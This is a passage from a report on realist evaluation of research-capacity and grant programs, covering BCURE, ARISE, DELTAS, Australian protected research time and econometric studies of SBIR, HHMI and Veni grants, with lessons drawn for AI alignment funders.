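The questions should also change as the evaluator learns more. In Manzano's account, the evaluator mostly collects possible theories in the early phase, refines them in the middle phase, and settles the few that remain in the late phase. In the middle phase, the evaluator can confront an informant with conflicting evidence, such as a colleague's account that differs from the official guidance. An experienced evaluator may get through the first two phases in a single conversation.

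People may agree with whatever theory they hear. Bonell, Warren and Melendez-Torres (2022), in *Methodological reflections on using qualitative research to explore the causal mechanisms*, suggest asking what people did in response to a program, under what conditions and with what consequences, and inferring the mechanism from the answers. According to Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo, Bonell and colleagues also propose reversing the order of the realist interview, so that informants first tell the story in their own words and the evaluator introduces the theory afterward. This order seems better for a funder, because a grantee who mentions a mechanism unprompted gives stronger evidence for it than one who only agrees with it.

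Realist interviews are rare in realist evaluation. Of the studies in the review, 97% used interviews and 32% used only interviews, but only 28 studies used realist interviews. Just over half included observation or documents, and about a quarter included a survey. Many evaluators seem to test their theories with interviews they didn't design for that purpose.

### When informants want to please the funder

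A grantee who hopes for a second grant has an incentive to say that the first one worked. Itad expected officials whose ministries might want more aid to have the same incentive. It also recognized that people may sincerely credit a program with a change that had other causes.

The simplest check was to ask for an example and, if possible, a document the person had written since the training. Interviewers also asked what else might have contributed, including other courses and donors. For the last round, local consultants mapped the politics of each country before the visits so interviewers could raise rival explanations themselves, such as a president already keen on evidence.

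The team also sought out people with less at stake. In the last round, it wanted participants and program staff to be at most 60% of interviewees, but they made up 68% (142 of 210). The team met the target in Kenya and Zimbabwe but not in Pakistan, where officials were especially hard to reach and 39 of the 45 interviewees were participants or staff. Praise for the program in Pakistan therefore deserves less weight.

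After each interview, the interviewer noted any inconsistencies and possible motives. The team then rated the evidence for each finding as strong, some or limited. It didn't just count how many people agreed, because often only a few were in a position to know. For example, a skeptical manager who reads every briefing may provide better evidence than ten trainees who say their briefings have improved.

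Documents would have been the best check, but most officials couldn't share internal papers, and the projects had mainly recorded what trainees said they had learned. So much of the evidence that something had changed came from the same interviews as the evidence about why it had changed. Itad acknowledges this risk, and it is probably the evaluation's most serious weakness.

Alignment funders are better placed, because papers, code and job histories are often public. They can also have someone with no say in renewals conduct the interviews, and tell grantees so. It also helps to interview former grantees who have left the field, because they have the least to gain from flattering funders.

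### Using language models to find causal claims

To compare hundreds of interviews, the BCURE team used a spreadsheet with a row for each outcome that someone reported. Columns recorded what the person said about the program's contribution, other causes, the context and the mechanism. If the person had explained only part of a configuration, the team left the remaining cells blank. The work required judgment, and the team found it hard to keep different evaluators consistent.

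Language models can now do some of this reading. Causal Map (2025), a company that makes software for mapping causal claims, announced a study in the *International Journal of Social Research Methodology* that tested them as low-level assistants. The researchers gave a model with no special training a set of interview transcripts and compared the claims it found and labeled with the work of human experts. They called the results encouraging, though the company has a commercial interest in them. In its summary, the company stresses that the study tested whether the model could extract claims, not whether it could establish causes, so an arrow from "stipend" to "paper" on one of these maps means that somebody said the stipend led to the paper.

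In other trials, AI also conducted the interviews. One project described by Causal Map (2026) used an AI interviewer to ask people about problems facing the United States, then coded the transcripts automatically. It quickly produced useful maps of people's views, but the researchers still wanted humans to check the results. A trial at the University of Bath came closer to evaluating a fellowship. An app interviewed eleven part-time doctoral students about their studies, and Causal Map's software partly automated the coding. The trial provided useful feedback on what helped and hindered the students' learning, but eleven students are too few to show much about who benefits from what.

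A claim such as "the stipend got my paper finished" is only part of a configuration, so someone still has to ask follow-up questions.

Realist interviews create a further difficulty because the interviewer states theories aloud. The transcript therefore contains causal claims that the informant never made, or accepted only with a polite "yes". Software that counted those claims would find support for every theory the evaluator mentioned. The BCURE spreadsheet had a column recording whether the interviewer had put a theory to the speaker or the evaluator had inferred it from the speaker's account. Automated coding should keep that column, because more capable models will presumably extract claims more accurately, but this won't show whether the speaker was being polite.

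### Revising the theory

After collecting evidence, the evaluator has to ask what could have produced the pattern in it. Realists call this *retroduction*. *'For Want of a Nail'* (2023), an article on the evaluation of end-of-life care, defines it as looking backward for an explanation of how and why things may be, and criticizes realist reports for often hiding this step.

Suppose a funder gives forty people the same six-month grant. Everyone writes a good report, but a year later most of those who worked in a shared office are still in alignment, while most of those who worked at home are not. The amount of money can't explain the difference, and if the reports were equally good, research skill probably can't either. Perhaps the people in the office heard about jobs over lunch. If so, people at home who talked to other researchers every week should have stayed in the field too. Or perhaps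 only people who were already committed sought out an office. If so, working in an office should have made no difference to grantees whom the funder placed there. Retroduction produces these possible explanations, but the evaluator needs further evidence to choose between them.

BCURE's evaluators reasoned this way about training. Many trainees in Pakistan did not change how they worked, while some in Kenya, Sierra Leone and Zimbabwe did, so new skills alone could not be enough. The difference seemed to depend partly on whether anyone rewarded or required the use of evidence. The team therefore stopped treating such incentives as a separate theory and made them a condition for training to work.

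The theory about "champions", as many of the projects called influential supporters inside government, changed the most. The literature review suggested that champions work through "transformational leadership", and the first-round interviews seemed to confirm this. In this configuration, if a project supports senior officials who are committed, well connected and respected, they push for change from above and their organizations adopt new tools.

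Punton and Vogel report that in the second round, the team noticed that some projects were creating champions. A project would build a tool with government staff, the tool would prove useful in their daily work, and people who saw this became enthusiasts. The team named this mechanism "showcasing". Champions were now an outcome in the configuration instead of part of the context. The practical advice changed from finding powerful allies to making something useful with the staff.

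The third round added a political condition. Showcasing worked when a project could seize an opening, such as a policy that had become a priority or a problem that officials already recognized. Nobody could predict these openings at the start, and DFID's contracts tied projects to set milestones, which made it hard to change plans when one appeared.

Punton and Vogel defend their choice of showcasing as the mechanism by saying that any theory of this kind only approximates reality. They follow Westhorp's argument that mechanisms can be framed in many ways and that evaluators should choose a useful one. They therefore looked for mechanisms that would inform policy and that they could hold with "a sufficient degree of confidence". This is candid, but a useful theory can still be wrong. Leadership also remains in the final configurations, which include enthusiastic senior champions among the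 conditions for reform. A sharper test would have looked for outcomes that distinguish the two explanations. A tool should fall out of use when its champion moves to another post if leaders drive adoption, but it should spread to offices whose managers never cared about evidence if the showcased example drives it.

The final report presented five configurations. A fall from 19 to five sounds like a series of failed tests, but most of the theories went another way. Itad recorded what became of the 14 that were left after the second round:

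| Result in the final round | Number of theories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1 | Training gives a project a "foot in the door" for wider reforms |
| Confirmed and refined | 5 | Showcasing |
| Limited evidence, merged into one tentative theory | 2 | Trained officials' better work impresses senior staff |
| Broadly confirmed in Zimbabwe only, then left out | 2 | A local partner becomes a lasting national center |
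| Not directly tested | 4 | Coaching builds officials' confidence |

In all four countries, political skill and close, flexible support did much more to gain access than starting with training did. This was the one clear rejection, and it suggests that the wording "One idea we have is" did not push everyone into agreement.

The five configurations contained seven mechanisms. One, "critical mass", is the idea that once enough officials change their habits, the change spreads by itself. The evaluators had not yet seen this happen. Another, "adoption", means that senior officials decide to adopt a tool, but the configurations also list adoption as an outcome. The other five are showcasing, confidence in one's own skills, tools that make a job easier, rewards and requirements, and "accompaniment", in which a trusted outside partner works alongside officials through a reform.

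The main conclusion of Itad's *BCURE Evaluation* (2018) is that a lack of skills is only one of many things that keep governments from using evidence, and that programs must also deal with politics. DFID accepted the evaluation's recommendations in its *Management Response Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence*, then designed a £17 million successor with more flexible management so that projects could change their plans when a political opening appeared.

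## What realist evaluations of research funding have found

The closest evidence for an alignment funder comes from programs that, unlike BCURE, paid for research. Most were in African universities, and one was in an Australian health service. The research was on health, not AI, but the programs resemble a fellowship or a grant in that a funder gave money, time or supervision to people who might or might not become researchers.

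### One program, two kinds of career

The African Research Initiative for Scientific Excellence (ARISE) is a five-year program that started in 2022. The European Commission pays for it, and the African Academy of Sciences and the African Union run it. ARISE gives early-career African scientists up to €500,000 each to lead a project, and encourages each to take on up to four master's and two doctoral students. *Strengthening health research capacity for postgraduate trainees* (Mutua, Nakidde and Mukumbang, 2025) studied what happened to those students.

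They compared projects at two public universities. University A, in an upper-middle-income country, hosted a health innovation project, and University C, in a low-income country, hosted a laboratory project. University B, a small private university, recruited no students. The 19 participants were eight students, two project leaders, six research collaborators and three people from the organizations behind the program. Students told their own story before the interviewer showed them the theory, as Bonell and colleagues recommend, and they could correct their transcripts. The authors call this an Indigenous realist evaluation, meaning that it also examines who holds power when a European funder works with African researchers.

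The first theory drew on program documents, focus groups, interviews and a few published papers. The interviews at the two universities then produced two quite different theories:

| | First theory | University A | University C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Project leader able to supervise; African research partners; government money for training | Committed students; extra training from the university; demand for research across disciplines; few jobs in the field in Africa | Students who already hold junior faculty posts; full funding; time off from teaching |
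| Resources from ARISE | Money, expertise, equipment | Training, resources, opportunities | Training, resources, opportunities |
| Mechanism | Students gain knowledge and feel supported | Students feel inspired, challenged and empowered, gain a sense of agency and have their eyes opened | Students feel inspired, motivated, committed and empowered |
| Outcome | Experienced health researchers in Africa | Better skills, more funding, progress to doctoral study, jobs abroad | More papers, faster faculty careers |

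The first theory treated supervisory capacity as context, on the assumption that only some project leaders could supervise students. Mutua and colleagues later moved it to the intervention, their term for what the program supplies. ARISE requires project leaders to commit time to supervision and to draw on their collaborators' expertise, so the program itself provides supervision. They moved research partnerships for the same reason, and removed government funding from the theory because ARISE provided the funding.

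This is the test for context from earlier in the report, whether a fact would be true without the program. If supervision is context, a funder should look for applicants who already have a good supervisor. If it is a resource, the funder can write it into the grant and check that students receive it. The authors may have reclassified too much as a resource, though. A program can require someone to spend hours supervising, but a first-time supervisor may still be bad at it. The hours are a resource, but the project leader's existing skill is still context. The theory for University C still lists full funding as context, although one collaborator there credited the money to ARISE, which would make it a resource by the same test.

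At University A, the students learned new skills, won funding and moved from master's to doctoral study. Some then left Africa, saying that their specialized fields offered few jobs there and that what they had learned helped them find work in Europe. One master's student said that "the ARISE equipped me with the skills to fly". A doctoral student said that the program was meant to build research capacity in Africa, but that "the capacity benefits Europe, whose capacity is already established."

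The University C students in the second theory already had junior faculty posts, and the university gave them time off to do research. One of them visited a European partner's laboratory, learned to use its facilities, published papers and was promoted to lecturer at home. So contact with Europe doesn't seem to be enough to make people emigrate. National poverty can't explain the difference either, because the students who left came from the university in the richer country.

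A secure post may have kept the University C students at home, or their field may have offered more work locally. If the post made the difference, junior faculty should stay even in fields with few other jobs, and students without posts should be more likely to leave even when their field is hiring. The evaluation has only one university of each kind, so it can't separate the two explanations. A funder who believes the first would choose trainees who have a post or arrange one before the training begins, while a funder who believes the second would choose fields in which local employers are hiring.

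When the evaluators raised the problem with the program's partners, one replied that there was no simple solution because "you cannot control people and their desires". The partner mentioned other programs that give African researchers abroad grants to return home. These grants may help, but the researchers might not have left if they had had jobs at home.

The theory for University A lists four contexts, five mechanisms and five outcomes without showing which context goes with which outcome. A shortage of local jobs may well explain why people emigrated, but hardly why their skills improved. Emigration would be clearer as its own configuration: *if students gain specialized skills and find few jobs in their field at home, they take jobs abroad, because they can use those skills there.* The role of commitment is also hard to judge. One student recalled that the project leader had asked questions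 to gauge commitment before recruiting, so there may have been few uncommitted students to compare with.

The authors acknowledge that two cases and a small number of interviews could not measure outcome patterns, and they don't report how many students left. It was also too early for them to confirm or reject the outcome in the first theory, a career as an experienced health researcher in Africa.

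### Buying time for research

Time away from other duties helped at University C, and the Gold Coast health service in Queensland, Australia, funds such time directly. It pays for someone else to see a clinician's patients for up to four weeks so that the clinician can do research. The scheme is open to about 880 allied health professionals, including physiotherapists, dietitians and speech pathologists. They can take the four weeks all at once or spread them out, for example as one day a week for 20 weeks, and a research fellow employed by the service helps them plan the work.

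The service made 34 awards between August 2014 and February 2017, at an average cost of about AUD 8,080 each. For *Outcomes of a funding initiative to promote allied health research activity*, Hilder, Mickan and colleagues (2020) interviewed ten of the 13 recipients they invited, one to three years after their awards. All ten had little or no research experience. The four who used the time to write a journal article all finished it, and journals had accepted two of the articles by the time of the interviews. Two of the four who worked on an ethics application submitted it. Three of the ten said their research had affected patient care.

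Hilder and colleagues explain the results with four configurations:

1. Clinicians with a supportive team leader and access to research fellows and a library had time to use that help. They produced research, gained skills and encouraged their teams.
2. Clinicians who were also enrolled in a research degree had the motivation to finish and got similar results, whether or not their team leader was supportive.
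3. Where a clinician had specialist skills and someone less experienced provided the cover, colleagues ended up with more work.
4. Where two people from different professions applied together, they struggled to get away at the same time and their project stalled.

The second configuration is useful to funders because it covers what happens after the funding ends. One doctoral student said the project "barely would have moved" beyond the four weeks of cover without the degree. Two other recipients couldn't find time to continue afterward and looked for more funding. University deadlines probably kept the three degree students working on their projects, although the authors concede that they might have done just as well without the award.

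For one recipient, the service couldn't find a suitably qualified clinician to provide cover, and the research soon stopped. The service had offered money, but that could free the recipient's time only if someone else could do the job. An intensive care clinician also said it was hard to find a replacement with the right skills. Some team leaders brought in a new graduate, whom the rest of the team had to support. One clinician returned to find that parts of the job had not been done.

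In the third and fourth configurations, the mechanism is an arrangement, such as inexperienced cover, so the reader has to guess how people responded to it. The researchers also asked award winners, but not their colleagues, about the burden on colleagues. The sample probably makes the scheme look better than it is, because people's reasons for declining an interview included a heavy workload and no longer being involved in the project.

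Protected time may also have a symbolic effect, separate from the hours it provides. Cooke, Gardois and Booth (2018), in *Uncovering the mechanisms of research capacity development in health and social care*, extracted if-then statements from 36 conceptual papers and grouped them into eight program theories. Five are practical, such as learning by doing and releasing resources, and three are symbolic. When an employer gives someone time for research, everyone on the team can see that the employer considers research a proper part of the job. A grant can have the same effect, even if it is small.

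This resembles the endorsement hypothesis, except that the message reaches people who never received an award. If it works, some of those people should start doing research too. All ten Gold Coast interviewees said they had encouraged colleagues to apply or would do so, and one believed her example showed new graduates that they could take part. But a colleague who spent those weeks supporting an inexperienced replacement may have concluded that research makes everyone else's job harder.

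Cooke and colleagues list an if-then statement from a 2003 paper warning that staff may resent a colleague who leaves the unit to do research. Another, from 2011, warns that if donors develop individuals at the expense of the wider system, those individuals leave for better jobs elsewhere. Researchers had described both side effects before either program began, yet the first theory for ARISE did not mention emigration. A funder drafting its own theory could save some trouble by first searching for complaints about similar programs.

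The eight theories are still mostly ideas about how funding might work, since the 36 papers were conceptual. Cooke and colleagues checked the theories against ten later reviews and found that no new ones were needed. But they found those reviews by searching for work that cited ten of their original key papers, so some agreement was to be expected.

### What grantees hide

Before ARISE released any money, each host university had to show that it could manage a grant. Staff completed an online self-assessment against the Good Financial Grant Practice standard, which covers finance, human resources, procurement and governance. Audit firms then checked the answers and supporting documents remotely. A university that scored below 60% could not receive the money. For *Dynamics in implementing the Good Financial Grant Practice standard*, Mutua and Mukumbang (2025) interviewed 15 people about this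 process, including project leaders and finance staff at Universities A, B and C.

| University | Estimated funding | Share from ARISE | Score | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $95 million | 0.6% | 69% (medium risk) | Rejected some recommendations and adopted others |
| B | $0.7 million | 95% | 99% (low risk) | Updated procurement and grant policies |
| C | $33 million | 1.5% | 94% (low risk) | Did not disclose that the grant system ran on paper |

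University C managed its grants on paper, which its own staff considered inefficient. On the assessment form, they said that the university had a grant management system but left out that it wasn't computerized. The grants manager told Mutua and Mukumbang that whoever completed the form had probably been afraid of losing the money at such a late stage. The auditors judged the university's capacity adequate, and the problem remained. In Mutua and Mukumbang's configuration, the inefficient system is the context, the assessment is the intervention, and fear leads staff to conceal a weakness that the assessment was supposed to help fix.

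University A, by far the best funded of the three, got the lowest score. Other international funders had sent auditors who discussed their findings with the staff, so the staff resented a medium-risk rating from someone who had never spoken to them. The finance team dismissed recommendations it considered unrealistic but used some of the others, including advice on subcontracting, to set targets for the department. The team was apparently willing to take advice and objected mainly to how these auditors had worked.

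The scores depended partly on how well each university managed money and partly on what its staff chose to disclose. Anyone who compared only the scores would have trusted University C much more than University A.

University C concealed a weakness to protect a grant worth 1.5% of its funding, while interviews at University B, where ARISE provided 95% of outside funding, turned up no concealment. In these cases, the fear of losing a grant doesn't seem to have been greatest where the university depended on it most. University B may have had less to hide, or the fear may not depend on the university's budget. The people filling in the form at University C knew the project leader, whose grant depended on their answers, and saw themselves as there to support researchers. If they were afraid on a colleague's behalf, even a rich institution might hide problems from a small funder.

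Mutua and Mukumbang recommend that auditors consult the staff and that funders pay to fix the gaps they find, which ARISE did not do. Consultation would probably have calmed staff at University A. It's less clear that it would have made staff at University C more honest, because they would still have been talking to someone who could block the grant. A funder could test this by making the award first and then asking about weaknesses, with money set aside to fix them. If fear is the mechanism, grantees should then report problems that were missing from their applications. Staff at University C did admit the omission to evaluators once the award was no longer at stake.

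The evidence for concealment comes from one university, and nobody checked whether University B, which had a near-perfect score, was any more candid. ARISE also left out the last stage of the standard, certification, so the full process might produce different responses.

### Whether trained people can change their universities

Many funders hope the researchers they train will improve the places where they work. One of the largest attempts at this is DELTAS Africa (Developing Excellence in Leadership, Training and Science), a $100 million program funded by Wellcome, a British health research charity, and the British government. Its first phase, from 2015 to 2021, supported eleven groups of institutions.

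In *Eliciting initial programme theories for a health research capacity strengthening initiative*, Mutua, Harding and colleagues (2025) drafted theories about how DELTAS, a program to build health research capacity, might strengthen universities. They used seven program documents and 32 papers on 26 research programs, then interviewed four people from the team that designed DELTAS. None of the papers connected contexts, mechanisms and outcomes, so the researchers made the connections themselves, partly from their own experience of such programs.

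Their four draft theories became three. In the first, universities with few research policies and little equipment can acquire both if their leaders support the effort. In the second, grants and training should help universities that already have both to keep staff and expand research. In the third, long-term funding, fair partnerships and political stability give researchers trust, respect and peace of mind, which strengthen partnerships and lead to useful research.

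The first draft by Mutua and colleagues treated support from university leaders as a mechanism, something the program would bring about. In interviews, the designers said the program needed this support to make progress, so the team moved it to the context. Both versions could be true at different times, since leaders who see a new laboratory open may be more willing to back the next project.

The other change was less convincing. One draft predicted that as researchers' careers grew, their departments might run short of people to teach. A designer objected that policies on protected time prevent this and that research grants include money for staff. The authors replied that, in their experience, small programs lack the money to hire extra people and can disrupt teaching, but they still removed the prediction. Keeping it and adding program size as context would have been better, because a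 program's designers are poor judges of whether it has side effects.

The Gold Coast awards were small but paid for cover, yet colleagues still had extra work because suitable replacements were scarce. The strain on colleagues may therefore depend less on the size of the budget than on whether there is anyone suitable to hire.

*Using the realist evaluation approach to challenge programme assumptions*, a 2026 conference poster by Mutua, has since reported results from two of the eleven groups. Where university leaders were supportive, researchers felt empowered, published more and won more funding. Where researchers could spend more time on research than on teaching, they also improved supervision in their departments and set up research hubs. But researchers who had learned to write grant applications and still had poor pay, no protected time and little national funding felt frustrated and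 vulnerable. Mutua concludes that training individuals is a doubtful way to change an institution unless it already has some basic support for research.

A university can also influence what people do with their new skills. ARISE ran workshops on writing papers and covered publication fees. Mutua, Otieno and colleagues (2026), in *Theorising research publication practices among African university-based researchers*, interviewed 19 of the 32 eligible researchers at Universities A, B and C. The interviewees reported better writing skills and fewer rejections. But their universities based promotion partly on the number of publications, and several interviewees thought researchers were now producing more papers of lower quality.

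The original theory treated pressure to publish as context. Mutua and colleagues rejected that theory and reclassified pressure as a mechanism, which the program triggers along with empowerment. The interviews don't really support the reclassification. One early-career project leader attributed the pressure to the university's promotion rules, which would have existed without ARISE. It seems more likely that the pressure already existed and ARISE made it easier to give in to. If so, the same workshops would not lower quality at a university that ignored paper counts.

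The researchers could also publish for free on an African platform, Open Research Africa. Some said they would rather spend their funding on fees at well-known Western journals. Waiving a fee has little effect on people who choose a journal for its prestige.

### What might carry over to alignment

Empowerment appears in all the African evaluations, but their agreement is not strong evidence because the evaluations overlap. Mutua led or co-led nearly all of them, and several used the same three universities. In the publication study, the researchers included empowerment in their first theory because they had come to expect it from such programs. The independent Australian team wrote about motivation and access to support instead.

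Studies can also use the same label for different responses. At University A, a "sense of agency" meant the determination to get through a doctorate. *Understanding global health research collaborations*, a 2025 article based on 32 ARISE interviews, uses the phrase for project leaders who controlled their own money and could therefore choose partners on fairer terms. A funder would encourage the first response by selecting determined students and the second by giving project leaders control of the budget.

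The contexts are easier to compare. Protected time mattered at University C, in DELTAS and on the Gold Coast. So did support from a manager or university leader, although the Gold Coast degree students managed without it. The ARISE students also needed somewhere to use their skills afterward.

These findings can only suggest hypotheses about alignment funding. The concealment of weaknesses seems the most likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to health or Africa. An alignment organization applying for renewal might not mention that its lead researcher is about to leave, especially if colleagues' salaries depend on the grant. A funder who asks about weaknesses only on the application form will probably hear about few of them.

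The lesson about replacements probably applies to people who keep their jobs while doing alignment research, such as a lecturer whose course nobody else can teach. It matters much less to a fellow who has resigned. Paying for papers may produce more and weaker papers wherever employers count them, and an alignment fellow applying for jobs may face pressure to publish even without a promotion committee. Fellows who take other work at AI companies are roughly comparable to the African students who emigrated, but those students left because they saw few jobs in their fields at home, and alignment fellows may have other reasons. The DELTAS findings are the hardest to transfer because much alignment research takes place outside universities.

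The samples are also small, and most outcomes are short-term changes that participants reported themselves. This is a common weakness in the field. *The development and utility of frameworks designed to evaluate research capacity building* (King, Ottrey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reviews that found that evaluations rarely cover long-term results or changes in organizations, and that the evidence on research engagement is mainly opinion and description.

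For alignment, the most serious gap is that none of these evaluations independently assessed research quality. The Gold Coast evaluators recorded which papers journals had accepted. The ARISE publication study relied on researchers' impressions of their own and their colleagues' work. An alignment funder who wants to know whether a stipend led to better research, not just more of it, would need someone to read the papers.

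## Grants: using outcome data to tell which mechanism the money triggered

The evaluations of health research programs relied mostly on what small groups of people said a grant had done for them. To study the same question, some economists have used funders' records to identify everyone who applied for a grant, including those the funder turned down, and then traced what they all did afterward. The three main studies discussed here aren't presented as realist evaluations, but each looks for outcome patterns that would fit one mechanism better than another.

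A grant can produce results in at least five ways, each with its own pattern:

| What the grant does | Whose response matters | Outcome pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Frees time | The recipient drops other work to do research | Large gains for people with jobs or heavy teaching, little for people who already have research funding |
| Pays for a test of an idea | An investor, employer or later funder sees that the idea works | Gains come after the test and go to projects that passed it |
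| Permits risk | The recipient tries something that may well fail | More outstanding results and more failures |
| Certifies the recipient | Other people take the award as a sign of quality | Gains start at the announcement, and a small award does nearly as much as a large one |
| Steers topics | The recipient moves to a subject the funder favors | The subject changes, even if the amount of work doesn't |

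Several of these mechanisms would help newcomers most, since newcomers tend to have little money, no track record and untested ideas. Finding larger effects among newcomers can therefore help a funder decide whom to fund, but it is very little evidence of which mechanism produced those effects.

### A prototype or a seal of approval?

The US Department of Energy makes grants to small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research program. In 2013, a Phase 1 grant gave a firm up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that a technology was feasible. Winners could then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million.

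Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, obtained the department's confidential records on 7,436 applicant firms, with rankings from 1995 onward. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, about ten on average, with the help of outside experts. They didn't know how many firms a separate office would later decide to fund. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser should therefore be much alike, apart from the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. If outcomes jump at the cutoff, the grant probably caused the jump.

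A Phase 1 grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and more than two-thirds of that effect came within two years. Winners also filed about 2.7 times as many patents as losers in the three years after the award.

Howell used the rankings to test for certification, meaning that investors trusted the government's judgment. If officials could recognize promising firms, a firm they ranked just below the cutoff should have done better than one they ranked near the bottom, although neither got a grant. But the chance of getting venture capital did not vary with rank on either side of the cutoff and jumped only at the cutoff, so an investor who understood this would have learned nothing from the award.

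Investors might still have trusted the award by mistake, and the rankings can't rule that out. Howell also interviewed about thirty investors, and nearly all said they learned little from the grants. One, at the venture firm Venrock, said that the grants "have no signal value". People don't always know what influences them, but the interviews are at least consistent with the rankings.

A second possibility is that the firms needed cash, however they spent it. In that case the $1 million Phase 2 grant should have done more than the $150,000 Phase 1 grant, but Howell found that Phase 2 had no consistent effect on venture capital. This result also counts against certification, because firms that win Phase 2 have passed a second round of selection.

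That left prototyping, in which the firm uses the money to show that its technology works, and investors respond. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a Phase 1 grant in May 2011 to test its equipment. It raised $1.6 million from investors that November, and its chief executive credited the test results. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), the published version of the study, also concludes that certification probably doesn't explain the effect.

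As a configuration, this reads: *if a firm has an unproven energy technology, and a grant pays for a first test, then the firm is more likely to raise venture capital, because investors can see that the technology works.*

The two grants reached firms in different situations, which weakens the argument from Phase 2. Of the Phase 1 winners that attracted venture capital within two years, 55% never applied for Phase 2. The firms that did apply were disproportionately those that investors had passed over. Money might therefore have helped the first group and not the second, even if it worked in the same way for both. In realist terms, Howell's comparison varies both the resource and the context.

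No one observed how the firms spent their grants, as Howell (2019) says in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department. The 2014 paper found that a Phase 1 grant had no effect on how often other patents cited a firm's patents, which suggested that the grant revealed how good a technology was without improving it. The 2019 report found that a Phase 1 grant raised a firm's citation-weighted patents by about 250%. Both could be right, since that total also rises when a firm files more patents of the same quality. But it matters to a funder whether a grant improves the technology or only reveals how good it is.

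The differences between firms are large but less informative about the mechanism. Phase 1 raised the chance of raising venture capital by 13.6 percentage points for firms under ten years old and by 4.7 points for older ones. It added 18.1 points in young industries such as solar and wind, against 7.2 points in established ones such as coal and gas. Howell reads these results as evidence that the grants help firms that have trouble raising money, which seems right. But they don't help distinguish prototyping from certification, because investors know least about young firms in young industries and would learn most from either a test or an endorsement.

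The grants helped firms more in cities with a lot of venture investment relative to the local economy, but also in years when venture deals were scarce. Howell calls the geographical result a puzzle. One possible answer is that a prototype helps only if there are investors nearby to see it, and helps most when they are being selective. The configuration would then need to include investors in its context, and a funder in a city without any would have to bring them in. Howell also suggests that so few firms raise venture capital in some cities that an effect there would be hard to measure.

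If prototyping is the mechanism, the department should make more small grants and fewer large ones. In 2012 its 111 Phase 2 grants cost $111.9 million, while its 257 Phase 1 grants cost $38.3 million. Howell calculated that moving all the Phase 2 money to Phase 1 would pay for 750 more grants. The department's rankings didn't predict success, so funding applicants further down the list is less of a worry than it would normally be.

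The same program may work differently elsewhere in government. *Biomedical Academic Entrepreneurship Through the SBIR Program*, a study of firms with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), found that firms that completed Phase 2 were more likely to attract venture capital, and took this as support for certification. The support is weak because these firms had also done more research and were probably stronger from the start. The study also found that having a star scientist raised a firm's chance of venture capital but not its patenting, which fits certification better because it suggests investors were paying for the name. Issues in Science and Technology's *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, written by participants in reviews of the program at five agencies, concludes that it works at all of them, but in different ways.

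### Permission to fail

A grant can also change which projects a scientist is willing to try. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biology in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and is forgiving at the first review. The standard NIH grant pays for a specified project over a shorter period, and may not be renewed if the results are poor.

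The study followed 73 scientists the institute appointed in the mid-1990s, and compared them with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but worked mainly on NIH money. The economists gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees, then compared how each group's output changed over time. Appointment raised the number of papers by about 39% and roughly doubled the number among the most-cited 1%.

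More money could explain a general rise in output, and prestige could explain extra citations. But the appointees also published more flops, meaning papers that attracted fewer citations than the least successful of their own earlier work. Prestige shouldn't cause that. The subjects of their papers also moved further from what they had done before, which extra money alone wouldn't obviously cause. Together these results fit a configuration about risk: *if accomplished scientists know that early failure won't end their funding, they produce more major papers and more flops, because they try lines of research they would otherwise have avoided.*

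The comparison is less secure than Howell's because the institute chose its appointees for their promise, and its judges may have seen something that publication records don't show, such as a taste for risk. The appointment also combined a long horizon, freedom and generous funding, so the study can't show which of them a cheaper program could drop. And the appointees were already among the most successful young biologists in the country, while a beginner might not know what to do with the same freedom.

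In this design, data on failed projects are the most useful to a funder. Most grant reports record successes, but a funder can't tell from successes alone whether a program encourages risk or picks good people. If a grant is meant to permit risk and hardly any of its projects fail, that mechanism probably isn't operating.

### What a first award does to the next one

Early-career grants have long-lasting effects that don't seem to depend on the research they pay for. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used review scores from the Dutch research council's Veni grants, which are for recent PhD graduates, to compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. The title refers to a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

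Near-miss applicants won half as much grant money over the next eight years as narrow winners, according to The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*. Bol says in a university press release, *Inequality in science funding* (2018), that narrow winners from the 2000 to 2008 rounds were also 50% more likely to be professors by the start of 2018.

Bol and colleagues looked for evidence that winners used the grant to do better research and then won more money on merit, and found none. That leaves certification, in which reviewers treat the first award as an achievement in itself, as the most likely reason for winners' better chances in later competitions. A second cause was that people who missed the first grant applied for later ones less often.

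The two causes call for separate configurations, since different people are responding:

- *If reviewers can see an applicant's earlier awards, narrow winners win more of the later grants they apply for, because reviewers take the first award as a sign of quality.*
- *If early-career researchers narrowly miss a grant, they win less money later, because they conclude that applying again isn't worth it.*

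Funders could test both configurations cheaply. If the first is right, hiding earlier awards from reviewers should close part of the gap. If the second is right, so should writing to near-miss applicants to urge them to reapply. Bol suggests similar measures in the press release.

The second configuration also complicates every comparison of this kind, including Howell's, because near-miss applicants may have reacted to being rejected. The gap between winners and near-miss applicants therefore combines the good the grant did with any harm the rejection did. If half the gap comes from discouragement, a funder that attributes the whole gap to its grants would be counting harm from its rejections as a benefit.

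Some researchers have argued that early failure can motivate people. But the near-miss applicants who carry on may be unusually determined, so comparing only them with winners could overstate the benefits of failure. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication study, examined both ideas with data from several funders and extended the analysis from applicants near the funding cutoff to all applicants. The Research on Research Institute reports in *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* that the advantage for early winners held across funders and countries.

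An award impresses Dutch reviewers but not American investors, perhaps because investors put in their own firm's money and can ask to see the device, while reviewers have to judge a research plan and a résumé. This suggests the middle-range hypothesis that an award certifies its holder mainly to people who can't easily inspect the work. If so, an alignment grant would count for more with a university hiring committee unfamiliar with the field than with a research lead who can read the applicant's code.

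### How many people a test needs

Howell could compare young firms with old ones because thousands of firms had applied. Most funders have far fewer applicants, so it is worth calculating in advance what a funder can learn from them.

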